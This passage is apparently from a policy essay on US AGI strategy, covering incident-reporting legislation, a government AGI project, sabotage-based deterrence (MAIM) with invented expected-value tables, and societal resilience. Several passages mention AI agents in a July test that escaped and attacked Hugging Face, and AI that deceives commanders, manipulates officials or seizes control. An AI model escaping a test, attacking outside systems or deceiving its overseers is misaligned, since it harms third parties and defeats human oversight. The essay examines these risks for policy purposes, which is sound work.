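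| If a company does not comply | Possible action over a broken promise | Action only under existing laws | It would be breaking a federal law |

The requirement on AI-driven research is the most directly relevant to AGI. METR had to spend eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Under Trahan's revision, the government might get this kind of evidence from every developer the act covered, without needing an invitation.

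The revised bill would also override only state laws that are less strict than its own rules. Companies would still have to follow different rules in different states, which they dislike, but a weak federal standard could not cancel a stronger duty in California or New York.

### Voluntary or binding

The administration argues that companies should be responsible for making their products safe and that strict rules would help China. Kupor told CNBC that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance. According to MeriTalk, he said the government would not take the companies' word that they had tested their models. He also said that product liability and corporate responsibility laws already apply, and that slowing down would not stop other countries from advancing.

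The argument about China is much stronger against halting development than against reporting. A company can tell the government about an escaped agent in an afternoon without delaying its next model. The argument from existing law also has a weakness, because product liability mostly concerns goods that a company has sold. The agents in July were in a test, and Hugging Face was not a customer. Hugging Face might be able to sue for negligence, but a lawsuit can take years and would not warn anybody else in time.

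A better reason to start with voluntary measures is that they can take effect sooner than a law. If Congress passed a law in mid-2027, it might not take effect until mid-2028. Under the constant-chance model, the probability of AGI arriving between early December 2026 and mid-2028 would be about 40%, 16% or 4% for median waits of 2, 6 and 24 years. The Accord's first deadlines come within weeks. Engineers may also speak more freely in an informal call than in a legal filing that several lawyers have edited.

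Critics doubt that a voluntary system will last. According to Hindustan Times, Trahan told CNN that the Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or only good publicity. A company can leave a voluntary system when a report would embarrass it or delay a sale of shares, which is when the government may need the report most, and companies that never signed have made no promise. Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in 2023. Three years later, Crowell & Moring finds that states and Congress are turning to legal requirements because the risks have grown.

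The critics have the better case on incident reports. A duty to report does not require Congress to choose a technical threshold that might soon be outdated, and it places little burden on an honest company. Congress has more reason to wait on detailed standards for controls and audits, since nobody yet knows which ones work. The Accord says it may make sense to write its steps into law "over time".

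Passing a law will still be difficult. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. They would need at least four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a Trump veto, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted. Trump might not veto a narrow bill on incident reporting, particularly if his own Force recommended one in February.

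Agencies could also write a reporting duty into their contracts with developers without waiting for Congress. OpenAI and Google, for example, might accept a 24-hour reporting deadline in order to keep selling to the government. The duty would not bind developers without federal business, and the Pentagon would find it hard to impose on Anthropic, which it has excluded from its own contracts.

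## A national AGI project or deterrence by threat of sabotage

The Accord and the FRONTIER Act would leave private companies to build AGI while the government or outside evaluators checked their work. Some writers think the government will have to lead the work itself, as it did with the atomic bomb, so that the United States reaches AGI before China. Others think China would sabotage such a project before it finished, and that the two countries should base a stable relationship on the threat of sabotage.

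### The case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government project in June 2024. In "IV. The Project", part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also considers a government project the least bad option.

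Aschenbrenner thinks that startups cannot protect their models from a determined Chinese intelligence service, so a company that built superintelligence would in effect be giving it to China. He also objects to a chief executive controlling what could become the most powerful weapon in the world, when governments are constrained by courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders. Competing companies might rush through the most dangerous stage of development, whereas a single project that was well ahead could use some of its lead to work on safety.

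Aschenbrenner does not expect literal nationalisation. The leading laboratories might more or less "voluntarily" merge, or work with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials, because Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project.

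Other writers share his worry about theft. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to protect their models from well-resourced states without government help. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. But the government can help protect a laboratory without running it, and NSPM-11 already directs the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships for this purpose. A single project would also put the strongest models under one president's control and leave no independent developer able to check the project's claims.

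The case for a single project depends partly on what kind of technology AGI turns out to be. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* argues that AGI may be "intelligence on tap", an input that thousands of industries combine with their own tools and knowledge. A government could then buy AGI from companies and keep only its military uses secret, as it does with most technology. The Pentagon already buys commercial models for GenAI.mil. Aschenbrenner's case is stronger if one model can quickly produce decisive weapons, because the government would then need to keep the model itself secret.

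A project could also start too late. Aschenbrenner notes that American officials formed a uranium committee in 1939 but gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000, and that the full effort to build a bomb did not begin until December 1941. The first test came about three and a half years later. Under the constant-chance model, the probability that AGI would arrive during a programme of that length is about 70% if the median wait is 2 years, 33% if it is 6 years and 10% if it is 24 years. A modern project could move faster because companies already have the chips, researchers and models. But it could slow the companies' work at first, while the researchers waited for security clearances.

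Aschenbrenner concedes that he is not confident a government project would be competent. He wants officials to start a couple of years before the crisis, so they have time to improve security and work out who would be in charge.

### The commission's recommendation

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, made a similar programme its top recommendation, urging Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. MeriTalk reports that the commission defined AGI as a system that is at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

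Martina and Tong (2024), in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, note that the commission stressed partnerships with companies but gave no specific investment strategies. It wanted the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defence secretary to give AI equipment the Pentagon's highest priority rating, which requires suppliers to fill those orders first. These measures would have been closer to a very large procurement programme than to a secret laboratory.

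The recommendation included no budget or completion date. Critics complained that the commission had offered little evidence that China was racing to AGI. Two years later, Congress has not created the programme.

### What the government has done since

President Trump compared his Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project when he launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025, but its purpose is to help scientists design experiments and test ideas in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and new materials. He directed the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, the government's scientific data and new AI models into one platform for this work. The department had 270 days, until August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one problem.

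The Genesis Mission order supplied no new money, so the work depends on what Congress appropriates. AI companies can take part by agreement, but they keep their own models and continue to compete. The mission could speed up American science even if AGI never arrives, so it is a better hedge than a crash programme, but it is a much less direct route to AGI.

The administration's defence budget for fiscal 2027 comes closer in scale. It requests $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk. With its own computing facilities, the Pentagon could run and test models on secret data without renting machines from the companies whose models it was testing. However, building a frontier model takes more than computers, and the request does not set up a national research team to do it.

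The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4% of American economic output at their peaks, which would be about $100 billion today. Even if the Pentagon spent the whole $46 billion in one year, that would be less than half as much, and less than a twentieth of the cost of the trillion-dollar computing cluster that Aschenbrenner expects.

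| | Crash programme | Genesis Mission | $46 billion request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Reach AGI before rivals | Speed up scientific research | Give the government its own AI computing facilities |
| Who would develop the models | Companies merged or contracted into a national effort | National laboratories and separate companies | Not part of the request |
| Money | Trillions of dollars in Aschenbrenner's version, no sum in the commission's | Whatever Congress appropriates | $46 billion, if Congress agrees |
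| Control over companies | Extensive in Aschenbrenner's version | Cooperation by agreement | None |

Congress may not fund the request. The administration put it in a separate $350 billion package that could pass through reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority in the Senate. Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the package into the ordinary defence bill, but MeriTalk names missile defence, autonomous systems and munitions as the main beneficiaries. House appropriators called the use of reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated". Once Democrats take over Congress in January, the administration can no longer pass the package with Republican votes alone.

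Together, the two measures could help a crash programme start faster, though neither amounts to one. A president who decided on a national project in 2028 would already have some secure computers, useful data and working relationships with the companies. China's leaders might also notice these preparations and question the purpose of the computers.

### Why a rival might sabotage the project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a race for sole control of superintelligence would invite sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety and helped write the ten-ability definition of AGI. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the AI company Scale when the paper was published.

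They argue that Chinese leaders would have reason to stop an American project whether or not they thought it would go to plan. If it succeeded, the United States might be able to dominate China, and if the Americans lost control of their AI, it could threaten China as well. American leaders would have the same reason to stop a Chinese project.

Hendrycks and his co-authors also think that large AI projects are much easier to disrupt than to protect. Each side can therefore expect the other to disable a serious bid for sole control, so it should decide not to make one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war without being destroyed in return.

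A national project would be an obvious target. Satellites could find a huge computing complex in the desert, and Chinese nationals would have to make up a large part of its research staff. Hendrycks and colleagues think such a project would typically end in extreme escalation. They still want countries to compete by making chips at home and using AI in their armed forces, and they want all major powers to keep dangerous models away from terrorists.

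MAIM is harder to operate than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to respond to an attack, which it would almost certainly notice. Under MAIM, a state threatens to respond to a research project, and has to judge the project's purpose and progress before the harm occurs.

### What stable deterrence would require

Each side would need to know how far the other had got. Satellites can show new data centres, but much of the progress is in software. Even from inside Anthropic, METR could make only an uncertain estimate of the company's pace. Hendrycks and colleagues propose relying on spying at first and then on inspection. They suggest that AI inspectors might one day examine a rival's computers and report only whether it was keeping to the rules, though they admit this is speculative.

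The two sides would also need to agree on what counts as a threat. The paper rejects AGI as a threshold because the term is too vague. It focuses instead on highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology, and AI research with no human involvement, and treats the last as the likely route to superintelligence. If automated researchers made progress ten times as fast, a decade of AI development would take one year. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was 1.9 times as fast, with people still involved. A rival might start to worry somewhere between those figures, but the paper proposes no speedup that would justify sabotage.

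A threat works only if the other side believes it. The paper lists possible actions in order of escalation, from spying through covert interference and open cyberattack to physical attack and wider hostilities. The milder actions carry less risk of war, but they are harder to use as threats because a rival can fix a weakness once a state reveals how it could interfere with the project.

The last requirement is to keep any attack from escalating into war. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance, so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of an invasion. They would build large data centres far from cities and spare from attack those that only run everyday AI services. They also favour formal understandings that states will not fortify their AI projects. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the superpowers likewise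 limited their defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

A state also has little reason to hold back unless it believes that it will then be left alone. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, Karl Mueller notes that states can abandon agreements and that benign intentions can change. Rewards therefore work best when they continue for as long as the other side behaves well.

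Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades. They hope it would give states time to negotiate, and that the states would eventually develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision and share the benefits.

### When a state would attack

A state's decision on whether to sabotage a rival's project depends heavily on how close it judges the rival to be to success. Suppose a state is considering an attack this year and counts the rival's success as a loss of 100 points. The attack has a 50% chance of preventing a success that would otherwise have come this year. It also has a 20% chance of starting a war, which the state counts as a loss of 60 points, so the expected loss from attacking is 12 points.

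If *p* is the chance that the rival would succeed this year, the attack prevents an expected loss of

100 × 0.5 × *p* = 50*p*.

Attacking looks worthwhile when 50*p* is more than 12, or when *p* is above 24%. The constant-chance model turns estimates of the median wait into values of *p*.

| Estimated median wait for the rival's success | Chance of success this year | Expected loss prevented | Expected cost of attacking | Better choice |
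|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 29% | 14.6 | 12 | Attack |
| 3 years | 21% | 10.3 | 12 | Wait |
| 6 years | 11% | 5.5 | 12 | Wait |
| 24 years | 3% | 1.4 | 12 | Wait |

Attacking is the better choice if the median time to AGI is less than about two and a half years, and waiting is better if it is longer. Demis Hassabis's October forecast of two to three years includes that threshold. If an intelligence agency reports two years when the truth is six, its government will attack, for a net loss of 6.5 points. If the agency reports six years when the truth is two, the government will wait, for an expected loss of 2.6 points.

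An attack is more tempting if the state thinks it can hide its role. If it thought this would cut the chance of war to 5%, the expected loss from attacking would fall to three points, and it would attack even if it estimated a wait of six years. Mueller points out that attacks small enough to hide may also do less. If concealment reduced the chance of success from 50% to 20%, the attack would prevent an expected loss of only 2.2 points on the six-year estimate, and waiting would again be better.

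The example also overstates the benefit of attacking, because it treats a success prevented this year as prevented for good. If half of those successes were only delayed, the expected loss prevented on the two-year estimate would be 7.3 points, too little to justify the attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence is likely to slow AI development without halting it permanently. A short delay might still be very valuable to a state that could use it to catch up or negotiate.

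The numbers are invented, and real leaders would disagree about how many points to assign to a war. Whatever the numbers, a state has to act on an estimate of *p* while much of the evidence is inside its rival's computers.

### Objections and the authors' replies

The most serious objection to MAIM is that governments may not be able to tell when a rival has crossed the threshold for sabotage. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the Perry World House volume that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are almost indistinguishable and inspectors who tried to tell them apart would learn valuable secrets. They favour a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise. Their argument also applies to MAIM, because a government that cannot tell a commercial training run from a bid for dominance might sabotage the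 wrong project or treat every project as a threat.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspection, since showing that a project is harmless reduces the risk of attack. This is plausible for a state that is far behind, but a state in the lead might prefer to keep its methods secret and risk an attack, particularly if it doubted that its rival would carry one out.

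A second difficulty is that states could hide or disperse their projects. The paper replies that burying a huge data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could bring total spending to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still reach it, and a rival could threaten something else the state valued. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will soon hide the largest projects, though they would be weaker if developers learned to build superintelligence with far fewer chips.

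A project spread over many sites is also harder to stop than the desert compound in the paper. Mueller says the size and diversity of the American AI industry already make it difficult to attack effectively. For the same reason, the United States could not easily make itself vulnerable in order to reassure China, because it would have to persuade several private companies to accept the risk.

Better security at AI projects may increase the danger of war. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, leaving states without a limited response. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, and they want states to improve their means of cyberattack so that they never have to consider physical ones. But a larger cyber arsenal might also frighten rivals, who could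 not know that it was meant only for use against AI projects.

The paper denies advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities. It says it is describing a relationship that may soon exist, as analysts of nuclear deterrence did in the Cold War. Describing that relationship is not a call for war, but the paper also recommends preparing to carry out sabotage, and a reader can fairly ask whether those preparations would make sabotage more likely.

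Accidents are another problem. The paper notes that training runs often turn out unpredictably, which would help a saboteur avoid discovery. The same unpredictability would also make an ordinary failure look suspicious. OpenAI needed nine days to realise that its own agents were behind July's attack on Hugging Face. If those agents had damaged a Chinese laboratory during a crisis, Chinese officials might have had to decide how to respond before anyone in Washington knew what had happened.

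MAIM also assumes that the rival wants to stop the leader, which may not be true. Mueller suggests that China could instead follow closely behind, let American companies make the expensive discoveries, then copy them and put them to better use. In that case, Chinese spies would want the American laboratories to keep working. This is a reason for the United States to spend more on protecting models from theft and less on winning the race by a few months.

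### How secret a project should be

Aschenbrenner's advice on security conflicts with that of Hendrycks and colleagues. Aschenbrenner wants researchers to work under constant monitoring at a guarded site, so that China learns nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend enough security to stop well-financed terrorist groups, but not the strictest level, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. If the United States and China could not see inside each other's projects, each would have to guess how far along the other was.

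Miles Brundage, who contributed to the Perry World House volume, thinks the United States and China may have a common interest in tighter security. Each would prefer that the other guard its nuclear weapons well, even though each might like to be able to interfere with the other's weapons in a few situations. Similarly, if a thief can steal a model from a Chinese company, a terrorist or a smaller state might get it too.

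A laboratory can guard its models closely and still show outsiders how it is using its chips. But Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show how hard this is in practice, and a Chinese inspector would presumably see less than METR's readers did.

### Whether AGI could overcome nuclear deterrence

Much of the case for either a race or sabotage rests on the belief that the first country with superintelligence could dominate the others. James Fearon disputes this in the same volume, arguing that a country with AGI still could not safely invade a well-prepared nuclear power, because it could not be confident of destroying every weapon the other side might use to retaliate.

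To disarm such a country, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to succeed, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. An AGI might improve the plan, but the plan's reliability would still be unknown. The defender could add decoys or change its routines at random. Perfect missile defence would be even harder, because the other side could overwhelm it or deliver its weapons another way.

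Fearon's example is North Korea, which has about 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy. Its nuclear weapons still protect it from invasion, and even a much richer America would risk nuclear retaliation if it invaded. In his view, nuclear weapons changed conflict between great powers from a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, to an auction, in which the outcome depends on who will accept more danger. AGI would make a country stronger without necessarily making it willing to accept more danger.

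If Fearon is right, the loss in the example should be much smaller than 100 points. If it were 40 points, an attack would prevent an expected loss of only 5.9 points even on the two-year estimate, and waiting would be better. A crash programme would also be less urgent. Fearon is more worried about AI helping individuals and small groups to make weapons of mass destruction. Winning the race or sabotaging a rival would do little to prevent that.

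His argument has limits. He admits that he has no answer to an AGI that could manipulate the officials who control the weapons, though he thinks such an AGI would create even worse problems. Nuclear weapons also do not protect a country from an AI that nobody controls. And a government that does not accept Fearon's reasoning might attack anyway. Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, so he advises American officials not to exaggerate its military power while they are ahead. But companies and investors have strong reasons to exaggerate it, and they are more likely to be heard.

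### Whether a slow or a fast race is more dangerous

Sarah Kreps and Brundage disagree about which part of the race is most dangerous. Kreps thinks it is the period before AGI arrives, when governments are unsure what their rivals can do and where they draw their red lines. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the superpowers contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She therefore favours moving towards AGI quickly, with enough openness for governments to follow each other's progress. Once it arrived, AGI might help leaders predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade.

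Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger. Companies that fear falling behind test their models less thoroughly, and he notes that outside testers often get only days or weeks with a model that companies might once have held back for months. He expects similar pressure on armed forces. Automated systems could escalate a clash before people understood it, or a state could strike first because it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons.

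They disagree partly because their timelines differ. In 2025, Kreps expected AGI in 15 to 30 years, which would mean a very long period of uncertainty. Brundage expected that by the end of 2027, computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Some of his shorter-term predictions were slightly too early. For example, he expected AI to transform cybersecurity by the end of 2025, and RAND's researchers found such a change a few months after that.

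A second calculation shows when Kreps would be right. If a slow path takes 20 years and carries a 3% chance each year that one power attacks another by mistake, the chance of at least one such attack is about 46%. If the powers reached AGI in five years at the same yearly risk, the chance would be about 14%. But if racing raised the yearly risk to 12%, the chance over five years would be about 47%, slightly higher than on the slow path. Moving four times as fast therefore reduces the danger only if it multiplies the yearly risk by less than about four. This calculation leaves out any dangers after AGI arrives.

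To keep the yearly risk down, Kreps assumes moderate openness, including published test results and some information about computing power. She acknowledges that a state could lose an advantage if it opened up and its rival did not. Racing makes openness harder, because a state has more reason to hide its progress when a few months seem decisive. Events in 2026 support Brundage on this point, since Anthropic and OpenAI both had stronger models than the public could see.

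Brundage's advice may also be too slow to carry out. He wants common safety standards, outside checks and penalties for breaking the rules, but he acknowledges that past arms control agreements took years to negotiate and implement. If AGI is only two years away, much of the dangerous period could pass before an agreement took effect.

Some measures would help on either path. Mueller singles out the ability to trace covert attacks as clearly desirable, because it deters states that hope to attack without being identified and can prevent retaliation against the wrong country. It poses little threat to anyone else, and the US government could start building it before China agrees to anything or Congress decides whether to pursue a national AGI project.

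## Resilience as a plan that needs no date

A crash programme and a threat of sabotage both depend on guesses about when somebody will reach AGI. Some writers would rather strengthen society's ability to absorb damage from AI, whenever it comes. A hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down is better off whether an AGI, a criminal or a faulty update caused the outage.

There may also be no single moment to plan around. CNAS (2026) warns that AGI's emergence might be neither discrete nor observable. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, arguing in a 2025 essay (listed in their *At a glance*) that no threshold of ability will bring sudden effects.

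### A sprint followed by a marathon

The RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes the fullest case for this approach. Jackson starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a system with many interacting parts, two small failures can combine in a way no designer foresaw, as when one starts a fire and the other silences the alarm. If the parts are also tightly linked, the trouble spreads before anyone understands it. Jackson expects accidents to become a permanent feature of life because AI agents act quickly and unpredictably inside such systems.

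He uses "resilience" to mean the ability to withstand these accidents and recover from them. Risk management covers the steps that make accidents rarer, smaller or less likely to spread. He still wants developers to prevent accidents but thinks prevention alone will not be enough.

Jackson counts both as part of competing with other states. He treats the race to AGI as a sprint, followed by a marathon in which each country accumulates the benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that lost the sprint could win the marathon by suffering less damage. American and Chinese AI strategies include measures against risk, but he finds that neither treats managing risk well as a national advantage.

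He illustrates this with a runner-up whose costs are 5% lower than the winner's. His graphs have no units, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose AI brings each country benefits worth 100 points a year, and the winner starts two years earlier.

| Winner's yearly costs | Winner's yearly gain | Runner-up's yearly gain | Years from the winner's start until the runner-up overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
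| 10 | 90 | 90.5 | 362 |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 42 |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | 6.4 |

A 5% edge matters a lot if accidents cancel most of the benefit, and hardly at all if they don't. Jackson says the incidents so far have had fairly modest costs, which fall mostly on whoever caused them. That is closest to the first row. A bigger edge would help more. If the costs were 50 for the winner and 40 for the runner-up, the runner-up would overtake after 12 years.

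The example also assumes that the winner does not use its two-year lead to disable its rivals. Jackson sets aside such extreme outcomes, though Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks worry about them most. His argument is therefore more convincing if Fearon is right that AGI would not overcome nuclear deterrence.

Resilience could also make a standoff between the powers safer. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a more resilient AI ecosystem as an alternative to an all-out race, and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Measures such as backup water pumps don't threaten other countries themselves, but some Cold War strategists worried that very good civil defences might make a country more willing to start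 a war, and a rival could have the same worry about resilience to AI.

### What Jackson recommends

Jackson has advice for everyone from individuals to national governments. People who let an AI agent manage their money should keep a second account it cannot access. Firms should limit how many orders an agent can place in an hour, in case it tries to buy thousands of parts instead of one. Data centre operators should be able to disconnect one customer's misbehaving system without cutting off the others.

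Local emergency managers should keep communications that work without AI, and find out before a crisis whether they have the authority to cut a data centre's power. National governments have to coordinate these measures, because a firm may not pay for protection if another firm's carelessness could disable it anyway. Jackson suggests clear liability rules and insurance, perhaps with public backing for the largest losses, as the United States arranged for terrorism after 2001. Most of these measures work without identifying who caused an incident, which RAND's players found hard to do.

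Repairing software in critical infrastructure is harder than updating a phone. A water company has to know which programs its pumps run on, test the repair and often wait for a planned shutdown to install it. Releasing updates quickly can also be dangerous. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, and people had to fix them by hand. Jackson cites estimates of more than $5 billion in losses for American firms and about $13 billion worldwide. Installing each update on a few machines first would reduce this danger but leave the others exposed for longer.

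Emergency services need spare capacity because AI incidents could come on top of ordinary ones. A dispatch centre that normally uses 90% of its capacity can handle only 11% more calls, while one that uses 70% can handle 43% more. Spare capacity means paying for staff and equipment that are idle on most days. Neighbouring districts can share some of this cost by agreeing to help each other, but the arrangement fails if the same incident hits them all.

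### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can order custom DNA online from companies that make it chemically. A company that screens its orders uses software to compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If the software finds a match, a specialist checks whether the matching part is harmful, since dangerous organisms share many harmless genes with safe ones. The company also checks who the customer is and why they want the DNA. It can then fill the order, refuse it or alert the authorities.

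Screening mainly obstructs people who have no other way to get a pathogen, including the "empowered non-experts" on Mitre's list. It does little against a state with its own equipment, and nothing against a natural outbreak. A determined buyer might evade it by splitting an order among several companies or using one that does not screen.

AI can weaken screening as well. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After developers updated the software, it still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work, so developers have to keep improving it.

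Screening a DNA order can cost little. Suppose a company receives 10,000 orders a month, its software flags 2% of them, and a specialist who costs $100 an hour spends an hour on each flagged order. The checks cost $20,000 a month, or $2 an order. If stricter rules raised the share flagged to 10%, the checks would cost $10 an order. The software doesn't have to add much, since SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, offers screening for free. But a company that skips the checks can charge slightly less, which is a good reason to require them of every company.

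Kapoor and Narayanan also recommend better screening, along with tracking access to dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. They point out that an attacker also needs equipment and practical skill, so governments can intervene at several points without restricting AI models.

### Keeping manual fallbacks

Jackson wants infrastructure operators to be able to return to older or manual methods if they can no longer trust an AI system. Armed forces could do the same. A headquarters would list the tasks it must be able to do without AI, such as navigating, sending orders and moving fuel. It would then keep separate radios and recent offline copies of its data, decide who can order the switch away from AI, and practise with the AI turned off.

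The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack satellite navigation. The same kind of fallback helps against a cyberattack, a bad update, a supplier's withdrawal or a model that commanders suspect of deceiving them.

The main burden is staff time. If a staff of 200 practised without AI for two days each quarter, it would take 1,600 working days a year, about 3% of the total. The fallback would also be slower than the system it replaced. Lacey, who expects people to be too slow for the decisive battles, would presumably say that a force relying on the fallback against an enemy with working AI had already lost. But the enemy's systems might be failing too, and a slow headquarters is still better than one that can't issue orders.

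Operators of civilian infrastructure can decide whether to maintain a manual fallback without forecasting AGI. Suppose a power company pays $6 million a year to keep manual controls and trained crews, which would reduce the losses from a control system failure by $150 million. The fallback is worth having if the chance of such a failure from any cause, including an AGI or a bug, is above 4% a year.

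### Why adoption might be slow

Narayanan and Kapoor think that society will usually have time to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. They expect a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution, but over decades, because there are separate limits on how fast developers can turn better models into products, how fast people start using them, and how fast organisations change the way they work.

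When electricity arrived, factory owners first used electric generators to replace their steam engines and gained little. The large gains took about 40 years because owners had to rearrange factories around assembly lines and change how they hired and trained workers.

Narayanan argued in July 2026 that this account still fitted the evidence. In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), he reported that AI agents' accuracy had risen dramatically over about two years, while their reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks is useful for those tasks, but one that might fail at any task 30% of the time is much harder to use unsupervised. In August, he and Kapoor wrote, based on two case studies, that agents could not yet do open-ended AI research.

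Some adoption has been faster than the electricity example suggests, as with the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. But the Pentagon has not yet reorganised its work around AI, so Narayanan could fairly say that the slowest stage has barely begun.

Attackers can skip that stage, as Kapoor and Narayanan concede, so their case for resilience does not depend on slow adoption. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asked whether AI was normal and concluded that its dangers justified extraordinary restrictions on companies. Kapoor and Narayanan reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that restrictions can gain only a few months before openly available models catch up. Better defences work against attacks from any source, including those models.

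Kapoor and Narayanan cite as a precedent software that searches for security flaws automatically. It has outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download it, but defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems. They admit that the early internet was much less secure, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

Governments neglect resilience because it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can act alone to restrict a few companies. A plan that needs no date is especially easy to postpone, so officials should give each measure its own deadline. For example, a water company could have until next June to show that it can operate manually for a day.

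### If a century of change arrives in a decade

Resilience built for gradual change may fail if AI improves very fast. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could soon produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, but they estimate that AI's total intellectual work is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. Once AI does about as much of this work as humans do, total research effort would grow far faster than it does now.

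To show what a century of change in a decade would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into ten years. In this version, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. People and institutions would not speed up to match. They compare this to living through the actual century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

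As another invented example, suppose attackers find a serious new method every two years, and defenders take a year to spread the remedy. At any time, an average of 0.5 methods would lack a full remedy. If attackers found methods ten times as often and defenders worked no faster, the average would rise to five. To return to the original level of danger, defenders would have to spread each remedy in about five weeks.

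Jackson expects firms and countries to learn from small accidents, but this works only if they have time to learn from one accident before the next. MacAskill and Moorhouse think trial and error would be too slow, and that people must do some of the work beforehand, such as designing new institutions and removing rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use advanced AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes a similar objection to Narayanan and Kapoor. It predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years, and will become so capable that the speed limits they describe no longer matter.

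Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits lie outside the AI system. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so society could control its effects even if AI improved itself. A superintelligence might design a drug in an afternoon, but the clinical trials could still take 10 to 15 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree, since they expect slower progress where experiments are slow or expensive.

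This reply is strongest for technologies that need factories or long trials, and weakest for cyberattacks, which an AI could write, test and launch entirely on computers. Defenders could use AI to write fixes just as quickly, but someone would still have to install them in a working power station. Some forms of resilience would also last longer than others. A hand-operated valve remains useful as hackers improve, while a list of dangerous DNA sequences can go out of date. Neither would be much help against a superintelligence trying to take control.

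### What evidence would decide

One way to measure resilience is to compare how quickly attackers exploit new software flaws with how quickly hospitals and utilities repair them. If attackers keep getting faster while repair times stay the same, defenders are falling behind. If AI shortens both times about equally, Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism about defence will look more justified.

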